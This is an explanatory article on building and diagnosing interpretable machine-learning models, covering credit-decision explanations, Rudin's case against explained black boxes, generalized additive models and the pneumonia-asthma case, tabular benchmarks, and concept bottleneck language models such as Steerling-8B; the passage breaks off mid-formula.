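# Designing AI models for interpretability: how to build, diagnose and correct systems whose decisions people can follow

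## What it means to build a model that people can understand

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how an AI model reached an output and predict what would change it. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used explicit rules, so its explanation system could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. Modern neural networks contain no such rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Some researchers try to close this gap by developing methods to explain finished models, while others build models that people can follow from the start.

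A refused loan shows what an explanation has to achieve. The lender's model turns the applicant's credit record and answers on a form into a score, the score falls below a threshold, and the lender refuses the loan. At least three people may want to know why.

The engineer who maintains the model wants to find and fix faults. Someone may have mistyped the applicant's debts, or the model may have learned a pattern that holds only in the training data. These faults need different repairs, so the engineer has to trace the refusal to its cause.

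The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score. The officer may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, but whether that should override the refusal depends on what information the score already includes.

The applicant wants to check the facts, contest the refusal or do better next time, and the law gives some support for this. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It added that handing over the algorithm is not enough, but that stating how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

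American rules require less. Under the US consumer finance regulator's official guidance, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The regulator also had a circular on giving reasons when complex algorithms make the decision, but withdrew it in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

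A letter that gives four reasons for a decision may help the applicant but not the engineer, who may need to inspect thousands of internal values that would overwhelm the applicant. Both need an explanation that matches what the model computes, which researchers call a faithful explanation. One way to test faithfulness is to change the model or its input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

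### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The loan application enters as a list of numbers x: income, debts, months at the current address. The network has layers, and each layer holds many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, which in a common version turns negative sums into zero. For a whole layer this gives

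h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is the table of weights, b the constants and σ the simple function. The numbers h are the layer's internal activity, and they become the input to the next layer. The last layer produces a logit for each option, which is a raw score. A standard formula then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "will repay" has a logit of 1.2 and "will default" has 0.2, the probabilities come to about 73% and 27%.

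The weights come from training. An algorithm runs through past loans, compares the network's output with what the borrowers did, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. People choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but not what the network learns.

Language models follow the same scheme on a far larger scale. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that keep a running list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in the text. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part much like the loan network, which transforms the information at each word and often supplies stored facts. Both parts add their results to the running list. After any layer, the list therefore equals its starting value plus everything the parts have added so far, and researchers can ask how much each part contributed. The model computes a logit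 for every possible next word or word piece from the final list.

People can inspect all these numbers, but doing so helps them surprisingly little. A lender could print every weight and the applicant would understand the decision no better. The European court made the same point about handing over the algorithm. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so it doesn't require the network to use one neuron for "high debt" and another for "unstable income". A single neuron often responds strongly to several ideas that a person would consider unrelated.

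A popular explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity that tends to stand for something recognisable. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, but a network could still fit in three features at 120 degrees to one another. Measuring one feature then also picks up interference from each of the others that is active, equal to minus one half of that other feature's strength. If the features are rarely active together, this interference does little harm compared with the benefit of encoding an extra feature. Large models have thousands of dimensions, where far more directions can be almost at right angles, and each neuron contributes to many of them.

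For large language models, this remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which individual neurons responded to several ideas even though the network had no more features than neurons. They also acknowledge that a network may use units of information that people have no word for.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method. In an inherently interpretable model, the parts shown in the explanation are the parts that compute the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for the difference: the readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A short list of lending rules passes because deleting a rule changes the decisions.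 A chart of how strongly each input variable influenced a neural network fails because redrawing the chart doesn't change the network. Some designs fall in between, sending part of the information through readable components and the rest through an unreadable side channel to keep performance up.

Most explanation techniques for language models are post-hoc, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The most common kind is input attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME makes many altered copies of one application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that holds only for similar applications. SHAP, which is based on game theory, adds the input variables in many different orders and credits each variable with its average effect on the score. Gradient methods measure how much the output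 changes when an input value changes slightly; for images, they produce a saliency map that highlights the influential pixels. These methods are useful for a first look, but they don't show what the model does with the inputs they highlight. Barez and colleagues also report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of one layer of a network to predict some property, such as whether the applicant is self-employed. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

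A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The standard version minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the strengths of the features and D the direction of each. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activity h. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models in this way, and they can strengthen or suppress a feature to see what changes. That might seem to satisfy Gao and colleagues' test. But the features belong to the second network, which only approximates the activity of the first, and many of them may play no causal part in the original computation.

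### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box here is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret.

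Rudin argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful input variables, once someone has prepared the data properly. People usually defend black boxes as more accurate, but Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for this kind of data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again brought significant gains.

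A recent study of loans gives this claim only partial support. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A readable logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; guessing gives 0.5.) The gap of nearly six points counts against Rudin's claim but does not refute it, since logistic regression is among the plainest of readable models and the claim is about repeated rounds of repair. A lender should measure the gap before assuming that there is none, and should compare the models on other measures too, such as fairness. The neural network was less fair, with a favourable-outcome rate for a marginalised group of only 0.58 times that of other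 applicants, against 0.67 for the logistic regression.

Rudin's main objection, though, is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it. The explanation is itself a model, and if it matched the black box everywhere, one could use it instead. If the two agree for 90% of loan applicants, the explanation is wrong for one in ten, and the lender cannot be sure which.

Even two models that agree on every output can have different reasons for their answers. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could use race to reproduce the scores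 even if COMPAS does not use race. Saliency maps go wrong in another way. For one photograph of a dog, Rudin shows that the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin contrasts COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS derived from data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. The two models have similar error rates. A judge can apply the rules by hand and see that they ignore the seriousness of the present charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know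 this.

Rudin also rejects the popular compromise of telling a refused applicant that "$1000 less debt" would have secured the loan. The smallest useful change may differ from person to person, and facts outside the database may matter more. The European court was more willing to accept such statements, but it was considering what an applicant needs to contest a decision, which is less than an engineer needs to check a model.

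Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work to build, since they require expert knowledge and pose hard computational problems, and that companies can earn more from secret models.

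### The reply

That rule applies only when an interpretable model does "equally well", and critics doubt that this happens often enough. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, inherently interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. The article cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Anyone who accepts this argument will need post-hoc tools.

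The reply is stronger for language models, because the most capable ones already exist and their makers did not build them to be readable. Post-hoc methods work on these models as they stand, while an inherently interpretable design usually means training or adapting a different model. Gao and colleagues find that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale. Rudin's rule, read literally, would permit a large language model wherever no readable model can match it.

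The charge of unfaithfulness also fits some post-hoc methods better than others. Rudin was criticizing separate models that imitate a black box's outputs, whereas researchers who switch off part of a network and record the effect are testing the network itself. Their findings about that part are more trustworthy, but Gao and colleagues observe that such detailed results are hard to combine into an explanation of the whole network. Even a rough explanation can be useful. Rudin describes a neural network that was using the word "portable" in x-ray images, a label for the type of machine, and grants that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the fault.

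*No silver bullet* argues that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin agrees that no single definition will work and wants each field to set its own. The lack of a definition is still a problem, because a decision tree with 200 conditions can be called interpretable even though people can't follow it. Rudin complains that common algorithms produce such trees when five conditions would be as accurate.

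For loan decisions based on a table of data, anyone who wants to use a black box should have to justify it, and Rudin's weaker rule is a reasonable way to require this. For open-ended language tasks, however, no interpretable model yet performs as well as a black box, so developers have to rely mostly on post-hoc methods while researchers try to build one.

### Five design principles

Gao and colleagues sort the attempts to build readable language models under five principles:

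- Functional transparency: designers use operations that people can read directly, such as a sum of separate curves with one curve for each input variable, and accept some loss of flexibility and training speed.
- Concept alignment: designers tie variables inside the model to concepts that people recognise, for example by making every prediction pass through a layer of named concepts (a concept bottleneck), which may require extra labelling or discard useful information.
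- Representational decomposability: designers divide internal activity into parts that people can alter separately, as in the Backpack language model, which stores several meanings for each word and adds them up with visible weights.
- Explicit modularization: designers split the model into modules and add a router that selects a few of them for each input, which leaves a traceable route but complicates training.
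- Latent sparsity induction: designers keep a standard architecture and train it to use few connections or few active units, in the hope that small, readable circuits will form.

A single design can follow more than one of these approaches. The choice among them depends a good deal on whether anyone can list the relevant concepts in advance. A lender can list concepts such as income and debt, but a safety team looking for failures nobody has foreseen has no such list. Barez and colleagues suggest that such a team may do better with constraints on structure, which let the features emerge in training. But a tidy structure may not have any meaning that a person can use. In ordinary models with routers, for instance, developers train the router mainly to spread work evenly across modules, so an engineer who traces an input's route may learn little about why the model gave its answer.

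## Choosing a readable model for decisions based on tables of data

A lender's records form a table, with one row per applicant and one column per input variable. Developers who want a readable model for such data mostly choose among scoring lists, small decision trees and generalized additive models.

### Scoring lists and small trees

A scoring list gives points for a few facts and adds them up. A lender might give three points for a missed payment in the past year, two for debts above half of annual income and one for less than a year at the current address, and refuse anyone with four points or more. A loan officer can do the sum by hand and see that a missed payment alone is not enough for a refusal. An algorithm can build such a list from data by fitting a logistic regression restricted to a few variables and whole-number weights.

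The cut-offs lose information. An applicant whose debts are 49% of income gets no points for them, and one at 51% gets two. Caruana, Lou and colleagues measured this loss in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on pneumonia patients in which medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and grouped other measurements similarly. A model trained on the ranges had an AUC about 0.01 lower than one trained on the original numbers.

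A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Standard algorithms pick the question that best separates the outcomes, then repeat this within each branch and never revisit an earlier choice. This can produce the needlessly large trees that Rudin complains about. A method called GOSDT instead looks for the tree that minimises

error rate + λ × number of endpoints

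where λ sets how much accuracy a smaller tree is worth. It avoids checking every tree by ruling out whole groups that provably cannot beat the best one so far. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared it with standard trees on 79 classification datasets. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train. Since the researchers capped training at five minutes, that is a small price for a lender who retrains a model a few times a year.

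Trees suit problems where a combination of a few conditions determines the outcome. If twenty variables each shift the risk a little, a short tree has to leave out most of them.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model can use all twenty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, a score that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a learned curve for one input variable, and each fⱼₖ is a term for a pair of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A person can plot each curve as a graph and each pair term as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

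Take an invented model of the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. Its baseline is −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 12%. For one patient, age adds 1.1, blood pressure adds 0.6 and a history of asthma subtracts 0.8:

−2.0 + 1.1 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −1.1

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.1), or about 25%. If an editor sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −0.3 and the risk rises to about 43%. For a patient with no other risk factors, the same edit raises the risk only from 6% to 12%. The asthma term multiplies the odds of dying by 0.45 in both cases, but the change in percentage points depends on the other terms in the sum.

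The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is the best-known modern version. Training starts with a flat curve for each variable. The algorithm takes one variable, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve. It then does the same for the next variable, and cycles through all the variables many times. Each tree uses only one variable, so all the trees for age, for example, add up to a single curve with many small steps. After finishing the curves, the algorithm ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and adds the best few. Repeating the process on random samples of the data and averaging the results makes the curves more stable, and the spread between samples provides error bars. Other versions use smooth curves or, as *FlagGAM* (2026) describes, a small neural network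 for each variable.

The method of Caruana and colleagues, an early form of the EBM, kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs of variables for the pneumonia data, which gave a model of 56 terms that a doctor could read in one sitting. Their second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full. But a doctor can still sort the terms by how much each adds to a single patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays.

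### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its 46 input variables came from patients' histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest x-rays.

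Neural networks were the most accurate models. On another of the project's datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that learned explicit rules had produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The project's doctors knew that asthma is a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia. Because of this risk, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but it was dangerous because the project wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk could have led hospitals to send them home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

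The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care and so looked safe. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the same data. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, an effect nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The curve for heart rate showed a fault in the records. No patient had a value between 40 and 120, apparently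 because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

The case is good evidence that reading a model can uncover faults that accuracy scores miss. The evidence for what causes the pattern is weaker. The doctors in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) say that early and aggressive treatment "probably" accounts for it. Nobody could ethically test this by withholding care.

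### Editing a term by hand

The obvious repair is to set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Additive models make this easy. Caruana and colleagues centred every term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician and several researchers used a graphical tool called GAM Changer to edit a model trained on the same data. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model gave asthmatic patients an average risk, and they called the edit conservative because the true risk may well be higher.

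Deleting a term is less safe when input variables are correlated. Suppose a table has columns for asthma and inhaler use, and almost everyone with asthma uses an inhaler and vice versa. The data determine the combined effect, say −0.8, but provide little basis for dividing it between the two terms. If training produces −0.3 for asthma and −0.5 for the inhaler, deleting the asthma term leaves most of the false protective effect in place. If training produces −1.4 and +0.6, the same deletion leaves +0.6, so the model raises these patients' predicted risk by an arbitrary amount. Opposing terms like these can also reflect real effects. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) gives the example of old age, which raises the risk of some diseases, and medication that lowers it, which older people take more often. Deleting the medication term would make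 treated older patients look sicker than they are.

Removing the asthma column and retraining does not solve the problem either, because the new model can recover much of the pattern from wheezing, chronic lung disease and other variables that go with asthma, where it is harder to see. Caruana advises keeping a troublesome variable in the data, so that its effect is visible in the model, and editing the effect there.

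An editor should therefore check who else an edit affects. When a user selects part of a curve, GAM Changer lists the other variables on which the affected people differ most from everyone else. The physician's group used this list when correcting a sudden drop in predicted risk above age 100. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

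Such accuracy figures cannot show whether an edit was right. The asthmatic patients in the test data received intensive care too, so a model that rates them as high-risk will score worse even if it is safer to use. The decision rests on medical knowledge, which can be wrong. In the same study, seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. The researchers had suggested correcting this, but five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". A lender that allows editing should at least record who changed each curve and why, which GAM Changer does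 with a history of edits.

### Why an accurate readable model may exist

The pneumonia model was as accurate as the black boxes of its time, and there is a theory of why this can happen. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that are nearly as good as the best:

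R(θ) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model and θ is the tolerance. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes a readable model.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) sketches the proof, which treats every possible model as a point in a space, with similar models close together. The proof assumes that any ball of radius δ in this space contains at least one simple model. If ten such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set must contain at least ten simple models, all nearly as accurate as the best.

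Both conditions can fail. The Rashomon set may be small, and simple models may be much less accurate than complex ones, for example when the outcome depends on five variables acting together. Even if an accurate simple model exists, finding it may take a long search. A rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is to train several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is likely to be large. On the pneumonia data, the AUCs of five methods were within 0.015 of one another, which suggests a large set. The gap in Alcarva's study of loans was about four times as wide.

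Credit scoring has also produced contrary evidence. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the work of Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at the company Fair, Isaac. On one dataset, all his models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on the test sample, and making the models more complex did not help.

### What the benchmarks show

Recent comparisons are less favourable to readable models than the theory might suggest, although much depends on the dataset. Among readable methods, EBMs are the best default. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of method and task on 216 datasets. EBMs ranked first on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and only symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did not score significantly worse. EBMs had a slight lead on the 79 classification datasets, but the other methods'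 results overlapped so much that no property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

That study did not include black boxes. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that neural networks used to have an advantage over additive models on large datasets with many variables, but that the gap has narrowed and dataset size no longer explained the differences in recent years.

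The hardest test is TabArena, a public benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built from 51 datasets after examining 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a recent version of the ranking with 99 entries:

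| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 34% |

The gap is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's. LightGBM adds up many decision trees, each of which can use any of the variables. This makes it more flexible than an EBM but also unreadable. Tabular foundation models are transformers pretrained on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

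By these ratings, an EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2%. But Elo ratings depend only on which model wins, not by how much, and many of the EBM's losses are narrow. The 1,254 rating is also for a weighted combination of many EBMs, while a single EBM with tuned settings, which is easier to read, is rated 1,220.

The results for individual datasets in Erickson and colleagues (2025) show where the losses occur. The first three rows below give AUC (higher is better), and the last two give the typical size of the error (lower is better).

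| Dataset | Rows | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 1,503 | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |
| Drug activity (QSAR-TID-11) | 5,742 | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.734 |

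On credit-card default data, replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves and adding interactions between a few pairs of features closed about nine-tenths of the gap between logistic regression and the best black box. The gap Alcarva found might have shrunk in the same way if the study had included an EBM. On a small diabetes dataset, the EBM's AUC of 0.840 was slightly higher than that of all three boosted-tree methods.

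The EBM also clearly lost on some datasets. On airline satisfaction, it had an AUC of 0.986, so it put a satisfied and a dissatisfied customer in the wrong order almost three times as often as the model with an AUC of 0.995. On wing noise, its error was 80% larger than the best model's. That dataset has only five input variables, so the likely cause is that three or more of them act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) names such high-order interactions as the main weakness of additive models. On the drug data, the difficulty is the large number of input variables, 1,024. Billa and colleagues also found that EBMs do worse as the number of variables grows.

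These figures weaken Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth. The claim held up fairly well against boosted trees, but foundation models have since become more accurate. The benchmark leaves out two things that matter to a lender. It includes only datasets that researchers can fairly split at random, while next year's applicants may differ from last year's. It also keeps each dataset fixed, which rules out the rounds of repair that Rudin values, such as correcting the heart-rate codes. A lender can measure the accuracy gap by training an EBM and a strong black box on its own data and testing both on the most recent loans. If the gap is small, it should use the EBM. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one attempt to narrow the gap, GAMformer, a foundation model whose output is a set of additive curves.

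### A readable curve is not a causal effect

The asthma curve correctly described what the model computed and who had died. It was wrong only as a prediction of what would happen to asthmatic patients without intensive care. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs could use the unedited model, because its patients will keep receiving the usual treatment. The hospital could not use that model because it planned to change the treatment.

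Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, measured the effect of this mistake in a simulated factory. Larger batches required more workers and used more energy, but the number of workers did not itself affect energy use. An additive model trained on 8,000 batches with all the variables predicted energy use on new batches with an average error of 0.2%, but its curves showed the number of workers having a substantial effect. When Zapata Gonzalez used the model to predict energy use if every batch had 300 units, the error rose to 10%. Additive models that followed the true causal diagram had an error of 0.4% on the same prediction.

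In practice, analysts are not given a true diagram. On four harder test datasets, the causal version of the additive model did only a little better than the ordinary one, and both had errors of more than 100% on such questions. Still, the factory example shows that neither high accuracy nor a readable curve protects against the mistake. Simulations in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) support this, since additive models tended to give weight to variables that played no part in the outcome when input variables were correlated. Additive models with similar accuracy can also have visibly different curves, an instance of the Rashomon effect that *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) illustrates with forecasts of bicycle hire, and at most one of those curves can be the causal effect.

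A refused applicant may see that a short time at the current address lowered the score. The curve correctly implies that the score would have been higher after another year there. To learn whether staying there would make the applicant more likely to repay, the lender would need an experiment or a well-supported account of what causes people to default.

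## Making a model decide through named concepts

People can read an additive model because each column of its input table means something to them. A pixel or a piece of a word means almost nothing on its own, so a curve for each would explain nothing. For images and text, developers can instead train a network to recognise named concepts, such as "wing colour" or "legal advice", and make it base its answer on those.

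### Concepts first, then the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. It works in two steps:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g, usually a large neural network, turns the input x into a score for each concept. The function f turns the scores ĉ into an answer ŷ and receives nothing else, so it can be as simple as a weighted sum. Training requires examples with labels for both the answer y and the concepts c, and it minimises two losses together:

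loss = L_answer(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

The left-hand term penalises wrong answers and the right-hand term penalises wrong concepts, while λ sets the balance.

Suppose a lender asks applicants to describe their finances in a letter. In an invented model, g scores each letter for three concepts, and f computes the log-odds of repayment:

0.5 + 2.0 × (stable income) − 1.5 × (heavy debt) − 2.5 × (missed payments)

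One letter gets scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which give log-odds of −0.4, or a 40% chance of repayment. The loan officer sees that the 0.2 is for stable income, but knows that the applicant has just signed a permanent contract. The officer changes that score to 1, and f computes new log-odds of 1.2, or a 77% chance. This correction doesn't require retraining the model, and the officer couldn't make it in an ordinary network, which has no single number for stable income.

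Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. Their models were competitive with ordinary networks, and correcting the concepts the models got wrong made their answers significantly more accurate. The corrections came from the datasets' labels, so a doctor or birdwatcher who is sometimes wrong would help less.

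The standard design also predicts each concept separately, so correcting one doesn't change the others. If the network got the applicant's income wrong, it may have got the debts wrong for the same reason, but the debt score stays the same when the officer corrects the income. Gao and colleagues describe a later version, by Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024), that learns how concepts occur together, so correcting one can update related ones.

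### Leakage and side channels

A bottleneck discards any information its concepts don't cover. If the letter reveals that the applicant's employer is about to close, and no concept covers this, f cannot use it. Gao and colleagues note that standard concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy in this way.

Training can lead the network to recover some of the lost information by encoding it in the concept scores. Each score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose g gives "heavy debt" a score of 0.91 for indebted applicants whose employer is in trouble and 0.86 for other indebted applicants. A person reads both scores as "yes", but f can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this concept leakage. The label then describes only part of what the score encodes, and corrections become unpredictable because an officer who sets the score to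 exactly 1 also overwrites the hidden information about the employer.

One remedy is to train the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concept labels. These labels contain no hidden information that f could learn to use. But f is then never trained on the imperfect scores it will receive from g in use.

Other designs, such as the hybrid models of Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022), pass the extra information to f as unnamed numbers through a separate side channel. This recovers accuracy, but the side channel may also contain information about the named concepts. If it encodes income, the officer's correction will have little effect because f still receives the old value. The language model CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove concept-related information from the side channel.

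Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list can express shades of meaning, but it can also hold more unlabelled information.

### Labelling the text for Steerling-8B

All these models had far fewer concepts than general text requires. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model has 33,732 named concepts and two side channels.

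Since no suitable list of concepts existed, the company made one. It split 6.6 million documents, drawn from the web, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks. A language model from Mistral wrote 10 to 15 tags for a typical chunk, covering its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million distinct tags.

Next, an algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, and the team added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment.

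Finally, the team trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and ran it on the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The resulting labels are rough. The same Mistral model that had written the original tags rated how well the labels fitted chunks that the annotator had not seen. The average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), where 3 means "moderately present". People rated small samples from the earlier steps and gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

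A separate study tested the names. Nine people looked at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without seeing its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent words in 17%. Participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 for the name of a similar concept. So the names usually suit the words, but these ratings don't show whether the trained model uses each concept as its name implies.

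### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in, beginning with the token (a word or piece of a word) it is most confident about, whereas most language models write tokens in order. Steerling-8B learned to do this by restoring text with randomly masked tokens.

The text passes through 32 transformer layers, which produce a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, the hidden state h. An ordinary model would compute its logits directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

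h = k̂ + û + ε

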